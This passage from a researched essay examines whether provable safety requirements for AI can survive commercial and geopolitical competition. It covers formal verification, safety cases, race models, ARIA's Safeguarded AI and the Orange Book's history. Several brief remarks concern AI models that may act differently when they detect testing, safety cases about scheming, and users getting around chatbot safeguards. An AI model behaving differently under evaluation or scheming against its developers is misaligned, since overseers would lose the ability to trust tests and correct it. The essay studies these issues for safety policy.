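# Commercial and geopolitical obstacles to verifiable safety requirements for AI

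## What a verifiable safety requirement is and what can be proved about AI

A verifiable safety requirement is a rule that lets a company build, sell or use a system only if there is evidence that the system is safe and outsiders can check that evidence. Regulators already apply roughly this kind of rule to aircraft, nuclear power stations and medical devices. In recent years, some computer scientists have argued for extending such rules to AI, and the strictest want a mathematical proof of safety before a powerful AI system may run.

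Some critics doubt that anyone can prove anything useful about AI systems, while others doubt that a safety requirement would ever be accepted by those who would have to obey it. The second group has reason to worry because AI companies compete for customers and investors, the United States and China compete for the lead in the technology, and a developer that takes time to assemble proofs may fall behind one that does not. To tell these doubts apart, a reader needs to know what counts as evidence, what a proof is, and how much of an AI system proofs can cover.

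### Grades of evidence

The weakest evidence a rule can require is the developer's own tests. The company tests its model on sets of questions, pays people to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and reports the results. These tests can find faults but cannot show that none remain. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT. OpenAI evaluated it for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

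Even a long test record without failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. However, zero failures in a million miles supports that bound with only about 63 per cent confidence. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound rises to three failures per million miles. The inference also holds only while driving conditions resemble those in the test, and other drivers may grow more aggressive around the car once they are used to it. An AI model adds a difficulty that cars lack, since it may detect signs that it is being tested and behave differently.

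An outsider who reads a developer's test report has only the developer's word that it is accurate. An audit addresses this by having an outside party check whether the developer does what it claims or what the law requires. Audits do more to make the evidence trustworthy than to widen what it covers, because an auditor who reruns the same tests on the same model will miss whatever those tests miss.

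A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer states a top-level claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. The developer must therefore show why the system is safe, whereas under plain testing a critic must find out why it isn't. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists expert judgement, tabletop exercises and forecasts as evidence alongside formal verification, so a reader has to find the weakest part that the argument depends on. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) did this for a safety case about whether a model is able to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developer's wishes. They thank Google DeepMind for publishing the document, and one person in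 particular for clarifying its intended top-level claim before they began. A compulsory scheme would have to require developers to publish their safety cases and clarify their top-level claims for reviewers.

Formal verification ranks highest. It is a proof, usually checked by computer, that a design or program meets its specification, a precise written statement of what it must and must not do. It is one of the formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying software or hardware and reasoning about its behavior. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that a test covers particular scenarios, while a proof covers every case within a given model and is only as good as that model. A proof is the strongest evidence there is for the property it covers, but that property may be very narrow, so a broad safety case that includes a few proofs can deserve more trust than a proof alone.

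### What a proof establishes

For example, a controller might operate two valves, A and B, that feed the same pipe with chemicals that react violently when they meet. The variable *a* is 1 when valve A is open and 0 when it is shut, and *b* is defined the same way for valve B. The specification is that *a* and *b* never both equal 1. The program handles one command at a time. It obeys any command to close a valve, opens A only if *b* = 0, and opens B only if *a* = 0.

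The proof is by induction. At the start both valves are shut, so the specification holds. Suppose it holds after some number of commands. If the next command closes a valve, it cannot leave two open. If it opens A, the program has just confirmed that *b* = 0, so only A is open afterwards. The same reasoning applies to B. The specification therefore holds after the next command, and so after every command in every possible sequence, whereas testing a million random sequences would check only those sequences.

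Plenty can still go wrong.

- **The specification may miss what the engineer cares about.** A controller that never opens either valve satisfies it perfectly. So does one that shuts A and opens B an instant later, while the pipe still holds the first chemical.
- **The model of the world may be false.** In the proof, *a* becomes 0 the moment the program gives the command. A real valve takes two seconds to close, or sticks on a piece of grit. The proof also assumes one command at a time. If two processors handled A and B simultaneously, each could see the other valve as shut and both could open.
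- **The hardware may fail, or may not be the hardware in the proof.** A relay can jam. Somebody also has to establish that the program in the plant is the one that the proof is about.

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) says that a proof depends on a property, a model, assumptions, abstractions and a match between the formal object and the deployed system. The paper treats these as the conditions that give a proof its meaning, not as weaknesses. This seems right, since a test rests on similar assumptions that are usually unwritten. But an inspector can leave only the easy part, checking the steps of the proof, to a computer. A person still has to read the specification and the assumptions and decide whether they fit the plant.

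### Proposals to make proof compulsory

The boldest proposal is *Provably safe systems* (2023), by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. It starts from the fact that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, needs only 300 lines of Python. People can therefore use an AI they do not trust. The AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets a specification that humans control, and a small trusted checker accepts or rejects the pair. However intelligent the AI is, it cannot prove something false. Computer scientists call this pairing of program and proof "proof-carrying code", an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis.

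Tegmark and Omohundro then propose building the checker into the hardware. In their example, a terrorist group wants to use AI to make and release a virus. The design software would not release a molecule without a safety proof, the data centre's chips would not run an uncertified AI program, the DNA synthesiser would not start, and the drones meant to spread the virus would not take off. They compare the policy to drug approval, where a company must satisfy a regulator before it can sell, except that machines would enforce this policy. The law would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that the hardware runs no code without a proof of compliance.

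Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs run under their plan will mostly not be neural networks, the learned systems behind today's AI, because the insides of a language model look too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover an algorithm, and AI tools would rewrite it as ordinary code. This would replace the product that the leading companies sell. Tegmark and Omohundro also see little sign that the regulations governments are drafting can withstand competitive pressure. Their plan removes the courts from day-to-day enforcement, but some authority would still have to impose the standard on every maker of powerful chips before the chips could enforce it. Chipmakers and their governments would then face competitive pressure, as well as AI developers.

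Dalrymple and sixteen colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, ask for a more flexible approach they call guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. For the two valves, the world model would include closing times and the chance of sticking, and the specification might be that the probability of the chemicals meeting is below one in a million per year.

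For Dalrymple and colleagues, the guarantee can be an outright proof, a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as the verifier gets more computing power. They don't require anyone to understand the AI itself, since the verifier can work on the AI's outputs. Above some threshold of risk or capability, the developer would have to produce the guarantee.

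They also show how uncertainty about the world model weakens the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system stays safe for *n* steps if the model is right. Then the system stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the system takes one step per second, the guaranteed probability is about 92 per cent after a day and about 7 per cent after a month. The actual probability may be much higher, but the proof does not establish that.

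Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models and safety specifications by how much safety each would give. The scale for world models starts with having none, rises through trained black-box simulators and causal models that human experts fully audit, and ends with formally verified abstractions of physical law. The scale for specifications runs from none to a complete encoding of everything humans might want in all contexts. Engineers already write specifications for robots that must avoid collisions. Writing one for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice does harm depends on a great many facts about the person and the world, and "harm" has no precise boundary.

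### The technical objection and the reply

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* makes the fullest case that formal verification will not work for AI safety soon. Dickson notes that no DNA synthesiser comes with a proof that it cannot make smallpox, and no drone comes with a proof that it cannot crash. He argues that such proofs would be worth a great deal of money even apart from AI, so if they were remotely practical, examples would be easy to name.

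The nearest examples are proofs about software rather than about the safety of the system it controls. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to show that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 would not fail through its own bugs. This did not show that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so even perfect code would leave about four fifths of it.

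Dickson then sets out what a proof about the physical world would require, starting with a model of the threat. To predict exactly what a new virus does to a person, Dickson says, one would have to simulate a human body of some 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one minimal cell for twenty minutes. The proof would also require measurements of the starting conditions, and a multi-year effort at Google to map a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. AI will help with finding proofs, but the obstacles lie earlier, in modelling and specification, where millions of hours of expert work have not removed them. Finally, the proof has to apply to the actual machine being inspected. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether it is the system that was certified. Checking would take continuous inspection of hardware and source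 code, which Dickson doubts the leading laboratories would allow.

Proponents answer that Dickson demands more precision than safety needs. A model may be vague as long as it errs on the side of caution. To rule out infection, they say, it would be enough to show that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell, without predicting the course of an illness. This cautious test would also forbid some useful gene therapies. For the synthesiser, a simpler approach is for a biosafety board to list the permitted sequences, so that the proof has to show only that the machine makes nothing else. A monitor can check whether the model still matches reality and, if it doesn't, hand control to a simpler backup. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

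A commenter under the essay, evidently Omohundro, argues instead that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified, rather than try to verify whatever they have built. This answers a familiar objection from computer science, that no procedure can decide how every possible program will behave, because engineers can restrict themselves to programs that come with proofs.

The reply works for closed tasks, such as a synthesiser with a list or a controller in a plant. It does not work for proofs about open conversation, and some proponents concede that guaranteed safe AI is a poor fit for chatbots. That is a large concession, because the most capable AI systems are largely language models. But Dickson's opening argument, that the absence of proofs suggests they are impractical, is weaker than it looks. It holds only if someone would have paid for practical proofs, and buyers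 may have had other reasons not to.

### The state of verification in 2026

For neural networks themselves, a typical provable property is robustness. Given an image *x* that a network *f* classifies correctly, the verifier shows that *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every image *x*′ within a small distance of *x*, so no slight change to the pixels alters the answer. Even this takes a lot of computation, according to *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), which focuses verification on dangerous misclassifications rather than on whichever wrong answer is nearest. A guarantee about small changes to one image is much weaker than a guarantee that a model will not help to build a weapon. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international statement of research aims, concluded that existing methods could not give strong assurance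 about how the most capable ("frontier") systems behave.

Results for AI agents, which act through software tools, are mixed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys 38 studies on verifying agents' plans. Tools that translate ordinary language into formal specifications usually produce correct grammar but often get the meaning wrong, so a valid proof may certify the wrong requirement. This is the same as the valve controller's first weakness, except that a machine writes the specification. Monitoring an agent while it runs is the most mature technique and the only one with demonstrated use in production, but its guarantees cover only the next step or few steps. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safely completed task.

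Proofs written by AI have advanced faster. Tegmark and Omohundro report that AI could prove 56.5 per cent of Metamath theorems in 2020 and 82.6 per cent in 2022. Most later research has stayed with mathematics, and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes verified programming as less studied. Companies are now moving into verified programming, and Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* collects their own accounts of their products. In one, Harmonic says its AI agent fixed bugs in a library for large-number arithmetic and proved a faster version equivalent to the original. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that coding agents could make formal verification practical at scale in the future.

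Formal proof is most promising for the infrastructure around a model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes secure sites for running AI models that apply formal methods to critical components, and argues that builders could start today with established technology. Because these sites have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

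### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began work in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author of the guaranteed safe AI paper. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build political agreement that powerful AI should run only behind a "gatekeeper", software that releases an output only after a verifier has approved it.

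ARIA has since changed both aims. In November 2025 it dropped the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he would more likely than not have chosen none of the applicants, because he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire the needed skills soon. ARIA put the £18 million into tools that AI agents can use to write formal models and proofs. It then shifted its demonstrations from systems such as energy grids to cybersecurity. One reason given on the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, is that events had disproved a hypothesis behind the original plan, that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses might not become openly available.

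In May 2026 Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. She writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper "has become less likely", and that the programme will work on society's resilience instead. She does not explain the change there. A direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach, so the programme looks to certificates, which are compact mathematical objects that are hard to find, easy to check, and sufficient to establish the property. The classic example is a quantity, like energy, that falls at every moment until the system settles. If an AI can find such a quantity, a small checker can confirm that it does fall. The programme runs to the end of 2027, and by September 2026 ARIA's *Funded projects* listed rolling funding open for cybersecurity work.

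### Three ways for a requirement to fail

So ARIA kept the technical project but gave up, for now, on the agreement that would have required anyone running powerful AI to use it. Such a setback can have very different causes. Suppose a government orders every maker of valve controllers to supply a safety proof. The order may fail because nobody can model the valves well enough to comply. It may fail because the proof costs more than the accidents it would prevent, in which case a sensible regulator would drop the order even if the makers had no competitors. Or it may fail even though the proof is feasible and worth the cost, because makers that supply one ship later and lose orders to those that don't.

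The remedies also differ. An impossible requirement needs more research, one that is too expensive needs a cheaper method or a narrower rule, and one that fails because of competition needs a rule that binds all rivals at once. Incentives are already a factor, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). It says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger reasons to adopt them.

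Outsiders can easily confuse the three failures. A company that gains by not complying has an incentive to call the proof impossible, and a company that faces an impossible rule may find it convenient to blame its competitors. Their statements are therefore weak evidence. Better evidence is whether anyone met the requirement when a customer paid for it, and whether companies resisted less once their rivals had to meet it too.

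## How competition and state rivalry can defeat a safety requirement

Suppose two rival AI developers split a market worth 10 a year equally. Either can verify its system, which means producing the evidence needed to meet a safety requirement. Verification costs 2 and, in this example, removes the danger completely. It also takes time, so a developer loses 3 in sales to its rival if it verifies and the rival doesn't. An unverified system has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm worth 40, an expected loss of 4. Its developer bears a share L of that loss through lawsuits, fines and lost business, and other people bear the rest. These numbers are invented, but they help distinguish a rule that fails because of competition from one that fails for another reason.

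### Two developers and one rule

| | B verifies | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A verifies** | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 0, B earns 8 − 4L |
| **A skips** | A earns 8 − 4L, B earns 0 | Each earns 5 − 4L |

A developer that verifies alone has sales of only 2 left and spends all of it on verification.

If B verifies, A earns 3 by verifying and 8 − 4L by skipping. If B skips, A earns 0 by verifying and 5 − 4L by skipping. In both cases, A earns more by skipping as long as L is below 1.25, and the same is true for B. A developer that pays for all the harm it does has L = 1, so in this example it would take fines or punitive damages on top of ordinary compensation to make verifying the better choice.

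The developers earn 3 each if both verify and 5 − 4L each if both skip, so skipping leaves both worse off once L exceeds 0.5. When L is between 0.5 and 1.25, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer skips even though each would earn more under a rule that made both verify.

Below 0.5, the developers would oppose even a rule that bound them both. Competition does not cause this opposition, because a monopolist would also skip verification, which would cost it 2 and save it less than 2. The public would still gain from the rule, since spending 2 avoids an expected loss of 4.

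Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to verify a system. Let *v* be the cost of verification, *d* the sales a developer loses by verifying alone, *h* the expected harm from an unverified system, and *L* the share of that harm the developer bears. A developer skips verification if *hL* < *v* + *d*. Both developers gain from a common rule if *hL* > *v*, and society gains if *h* > *v*. If nobody knows how to verify the system, *v* has no finite value, and if verification costs more than the accidents it prevents, *v* is larger than *h*. Competition affects the decision only through *d*, so anyone who blames competition for the failure of a requirement has to show that *d* was large.

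### A rule that binds one side

Suppose A's country passes a law that requires A to verify, while B works abroad and is free to choose. B skips verification, so A earns 0 and B earns 8 − 4L.

A's government might resist such a law even if it cares about every citizen who could be hurt. Suppose each system harms only people in its developer's own country. Without the law, A's country has sales of 5 and expected harm of 4, which leaves 1. With the law, it has sales of 2 and verification costs of 2, which leaves nothing. The law prevents 4 of expected harm but costs 5 in lost sales and verification. B's country goes from 1 to 4, so the world gains 2, but A's country loses 1. If harm crosses borders and each country suffers half of the total, A's country falls further, from 1 to −2, because B's system still harms it. Laws in both countries would leave each with 3.

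A government can avoid some of the effects of competition and state rivalry by applying a safety requirement to sales in its market instead of to developers. A foreign company must then verify its system or give up that market. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) recommends that democracies make access to their combined markets depend on verifiable safety standards. This approach works better when the market is larger, but it does not affect a system that a foreign army uses at home.

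Governments also compete for security, which Catalini and colleagues model as a country's own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows the growth of capability, a country that does more of it becomes less secure whatever its rival does. Both countries therefore cut safety to the lowest workable level and give up verification to preserve their relative position. This follows almost directly from the formula, which omits the damage an unsafe AI system does to the country that built it. Catalini and colleagues justify the omission by saying that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk and misalignment a prospective one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly predicts that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

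*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing work on superintelligence and racing, and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they fear it less than they fear the other's lead, both race. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but not trust each other to keep it, or the leader may pause while the laggard takes the chance to race. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a stable pause is small now but growing. They quote an objection from the American Enterprise Institute that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The two-developer game supports that objection to one-sided rules, but it gives no reason to reject a rule that binds both sides.

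### The race to the precipice

The best-known model of this problem is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

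Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more skill decides the race and the less a team can gain by skimping on safety.

When none of the *n* teams knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that reduces its safety level *s* by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning, rather than seeing an equally careful rival win, is worth *se* to the team. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases the reduction raises the chance of disaster by ε. Teams stop reducing safety when the expected gain equals the expected loss, so *se*/µ = 1/*n* and *s* = µ/(*en*), capped at 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

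Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, *e* = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **5 teams, *e* = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **2 teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
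| **5 teams, *e* = 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, while adding teams usually makes it more dangerous. The exception is when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance of capabilities is always safest. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team wins but takes only as many precautions as its lead over the second team allows. This matters for any requirement that relies on inspection, because an inspector who reports how safe a system is may also reveal how capable it is.

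On average, the teams gain nothing from taking these risks. When nobody knows any team's capabilities, a rule requiring *s* = 1 of everyone would stop disasters without changing how often each team wins. With two teams and *e* = 1, the rule would double each team's expected payoff, from 0.25 to 0.5.

In this model the teams choose once and cannot respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once capabilities run ahead of safety, and it would end both firms' profits. The firms race if the risk is low. At high risk, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader waits for safety to catch up without any government involvement. Either outcome is possible at intermediate risk. Information also has the opposite effect in their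 model. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the AI industry, where companies watch each other's releases and respond within months. However, its firms have a reason to hold back only from disasters that would ruin them, so a rule is still needed where the harm falls mainly on other people.

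Other recent models support Armstrong and colleagues' finding about the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. When the industry is split into more firms, more of those resources go to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that they do so because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

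*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe when they race. Requiring each to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety would lower that chance to about 54 per cent, while a common limit on the share used for capability research would lower it to about 4 per cent. If only one laboratory held back, the others would slow down only partly. The 75 per cent is an assumption taken from a published scenario, so only the comparison between the rules is informative. It suggests that a rule against running a system before the safety evidence is ready could reduce risk more than a rule about safety budgets, because it would also slow the race. That slowdown also gives developers more reason to oppose the rule.

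There is a little evidence on how real people, who do not calculate equilibria, behave. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 participants in a repeated race. An unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied. Many players chose it even though they alone bore that risk. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no significant difference. An exploratory analysis showed that players chose the unsafe move more often after their opponent had done so, and that falling behind tended to encourage it. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed, so it needs to be replicated.

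### Buyers, secrets, regulators and incumbents

The rival's head start is one obstacle to a safety requirement. There are at least four others, and some of them take effect only after the requirement has become law.

Buyers often cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one. If they could, some would pay extra for the safe one and *d* would shrink. But any seller can claim to be careful, so buyers discount the claim, and a seller who spent 2 on verification cannot recover it. Economists call this a lemons problem, after the slang for a bad used car. Catalini and colleagues warn of a worldwide lemons market for AI safety. The natural remedy is a certificate that outsiders can check, so the problem is a reason for a safety requirement as well as an obstacle to one. The certificate must stay hard to get, because if careless developers can get one too, buyers again cannot tell which products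 are safe.

Inspection can expose secrets, and Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is the main impediment to arms control between states. An inspector must see enough to confirm that a state is keeping the agreement, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. For example, a state has to reveal where its military bases are to show that it keeps a certain weapon off them, and an enemy could later target those bases (*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, 2021). In AI, the secrets would include a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), the training methods and the locations of data centres. A company would guard these from competitors much as a state would guard its secrets from enemies.

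*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that major powers may find intrusive inspection of sensitive AI sites politically unacceptable, though it cites the START treaties on nuclear arms as some precedent. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* adds that some arms agreements depended on both sides accepting that they were equal and vulnerable. States that hope for a lasting monopoly on powerful AI may not accept either. Hardware that lets inspectors check a specific fact without revealing anything else might make inspection easier to accept.

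Regulators may come to depend on the companies they regulate, because those companies have the computers, the data and most of the people who understand the systems. An agency without these may have to accept tests that a company designed and explanations from that company's staff.

Suppose the regulator in the two-developer game accepts token paperwork, which costs 0.2, in place of real verification. Both developers comply and save 1.8 each, but the expected harm from each system is still 4, so the legal requirement does nothing to reduce it. Political pressure can also make a requirement ineffective. *The Closing Window* predicts that AI companies will gain economic and political power, and cites a report that one of them apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics.

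Established companies may also welcome a rule because it hurts newcomers. Suppose an incumbent sells 7 and two entrants sell 1.5 each, and verification costs every company 2 whatever its size. The entrants would lose money and leave. If the incumbent picks up their customers, it earns 10 − 2 = 8, up from 7, even if it bears none of the harm. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics have made this charge against government intervention to slow AI. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offer an innocent reason why companies may support a common rule, which is that it relieves them of the pressure to sacrifice safety.

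It is hard to tell from a company's speeches which of these motives it has. The wording of the rule it supports is better evidence, since a company that only wants to keep out entrants will favour requirements it already meets. A rule supported for a bad motive need not be a bad rule, because in most of the race models danger falls when there are fewer competitors.

### When safety pays

None of these obstacles is inevitable, and liability is an obvious way to counter them. Catalini and colleagues find that companies invest more in verification as they bear more of the cost of failure, and that verification budgets collapse when they bear almost none. Whether liability is enough depends on how strong competition is. If a developer that verified alone lost only 1 in sales instead of 3, the threshold for L would fall from 1.25 to 0.75, and full compensation would be enough.

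A developer cannot pay more than it owns. If the harm comes to 40 and the developer has assets of 10, it can pay for at most a quarter of the harm, so L cannot exceed 0.25, whatever a court decides.

Compulsory insurance addresses this. An insurer with 40 in reserve would charge about 4 to cover an unverified system and almost nothing for a verified one, so the developer would pay for the full expected harm every year. Catalini and colleagues propose such guarantees for AI agents that act with enough independence, but they warn that private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks. Insurers also need standard incident reports and auditable records to set a price, so much of what a safety requirement would demand has to exist before insurance can replace the requirement.

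Reputation and large buyers affect sales directly. If a developer gained more than 2 in sales by verifying alone, it would verify even at L = 0. Reputation can increase sales this way only if buyers learn which products are safe, so it is weakest where failures are rare or hard to trace. A large buyer such as an army, an airline or a hospital group can hire experts to examine the evidence and refuse products that lack it. This solves the lemons problem for that one buyer, if it is willing to wait and pay for the product.

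Proofs may also become cheap once the tools for them exist. Much of the cost of an early proof goes into proof checkers, libraries of proved components and trained people, all of which later developers can use. Suppose better tools cut the cost from 2 to 0.5 and shortened the delay so much that a developer verifying alone lost only 0.5 in sales. It would then verify voluntarily once it bore a quarter of the harm. A requirement that looks ruinously expensive in its first year might be cheap to meet by its tenth, and AI that writes proofs could make that happen sooner.

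However, somebody has to pay for the first tools. Developers have little reason to build them before customers ask for proofs, and customers won't ask for proofs that nobody can supply at an affordable price. A requirement can break this deadlock by creating demand. Public funding can also break it, and ARIA is trying this in Britain.

Cheaper proof tools may not be enough to protect a safety requirement from competition. Catalini and colleagues argue that the cost of producing work with AI is falling faster than the cost of having experts check it. Formal proof avoids only part of this difficulty, since people still have to read the specification. Faster progress can also make delay more expensive, because a month's wait loses more customers when products improve every month than when they improve once a year. Cheaper tools are therefore enough only if the cost of proof falls faster than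 the cost of waiting rises.

### Five questions for each case

The game has exact numbers and history does not, but the same quantities can be looked for in any attempt to require proof of safety. The cases that follow all face these questions:

1. Could the checking be done at the time, with the methods and people available?
2. Who paid for it: the developer, the buyer or the public?
3. Who bore the harm when an unchecked system failed?
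4. Did the rule bind rivals, including foreign ones?
5. What decided the outcome, according to the decisions and documents of the period?

Cases where a supplier with no rivals refused a safety requirement are especially worth looking for, because competition can hardly explain them. The more likely causes are the cost of the work or that someone else bore the harm.

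## The Orange Book: the US military's demand for provably secure computers

In August 1983, the US Department of Defense published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, a rating scheme for secure computers that became known as the Orange Book after the colour of its cover. Its top rating, A1, went only to systems whose designers had formally verified that the design kept secrets. The scheme was close to a verifiable safety requirement, except that it covered secrecy rather than safety. Government evaluators awarded the A1 rating only four times over the next fifteen years, even though the scheme had looked well placed to succeed. The Department was the computer industry's most important customer, could hire experts to read the evidence, and was itself harmed when secrets leaked.

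### Why the Pentagon wanted proof

Early computers ran one job after another in a guarded room, so an agency could protect its secrets by controlling who went in. In the 1960s, time-sharing let many people use one machine at once from terminals in different buildings, so the machine's own software had to stop them from reading each other's files. Steven Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* describes two Air Force customers with this problem. The Military Airlift Command carried mostly unclassified cargo and passengers but occasionally had to classify a mission, so it wanted people without clearances to share a computer that held secrets. A Pentagon data centre wanted programmers with Secret clearance to write models that analysts would then run on Top Secret data.

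No existing computer could do this safely. Whenever the military sent "tiger teams" to break into one, they succeeded (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*). Patching the holes did not help much, because patches tended to open new ones. In 1972, an expert panel told the Air Force that it was losing $100 million a year for lack of suitable computers, and proposed an $8 million research programme.

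Roger Schell, the Air Force major who commissioned the panel, did not think more break-in tests would solve the problem, because a system could survive one just because the testers lacked imagination. He wanted to put all security decisions in one core part of the operating system, the security kernel, and pass every request for data through it. If the kernel was correct, mistakes in the rest of the operating system could not leak secrets. The kernel also had to be small enough for people to analyse completely.

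To verify a kernel, one needs a specification of what "secure" means. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, supplied the one that the military adopted. It has two main rules:

- **No read up.** A user or program may not read anything classified above its clearance.
- **No write down.** If a program can read file *x* and write to file *y* at the same time, *y* must be classified at least as high as *x*.

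The military had managed without the second rule for paper documents because it trusted cleared staff not to copy secrets into unclassified folders. But a program may be a Trojan horse, which does its advertised job while quietly copying secrets. The second rule lets it copy them only into files that are at least as secret.

Bell and LaPadula proved by induction, as with the valve controller, that a system that starts secure and always obeys their model's rules stays secure. In 1979, Schell told an Air Force audience that a kernel built to such a model would withstand even attacks its designers had never thought of.

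Real computers did not fully fit the model. A program that manages printing must read Top Secret files, so the second rule forbids it from sending anything to an unclassified printer. Designers had to exempt such programs from the rule and then show separately that each one could be trusted.

Programs could also leak information without breaking either rule. Suppose a Trojan horse with Top Secret access and an accomplice with no clearance can both open the same unclassified file. The Trojan horse can only read the file, but while it does, the system stops anyone else from changing it. The accomplice receives the secret one bit at a time by repeatedly trying to write to the file, recording a 1 for each refusal and a 0 for each success. Designers could not close every such "covert channel" without badly slowing the machine, so they limited the rate of the leaks instead.

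In 1985, John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory also criticized the specification itself. He described a system that answers any request by downgrading all its files and users to the lowest classification. He claimed that Bell and LaPadula's theorem held for this system, although it protects nothing. MacKenzie and Pottinger say it is controversial whether this refutes the model.

### What each class required

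For most of the 1970s, the Pentagon paid contractors to build secure systems to order. Marvin Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that these systems were hard to maintain because manufacturers discontinued the hardware and the people who understood the software moved on. Towards the end of the decade, Steve Walker, an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, pushed for computer companies to build security into their normal products, which the government would evaluate and, if they were good enough, buy.

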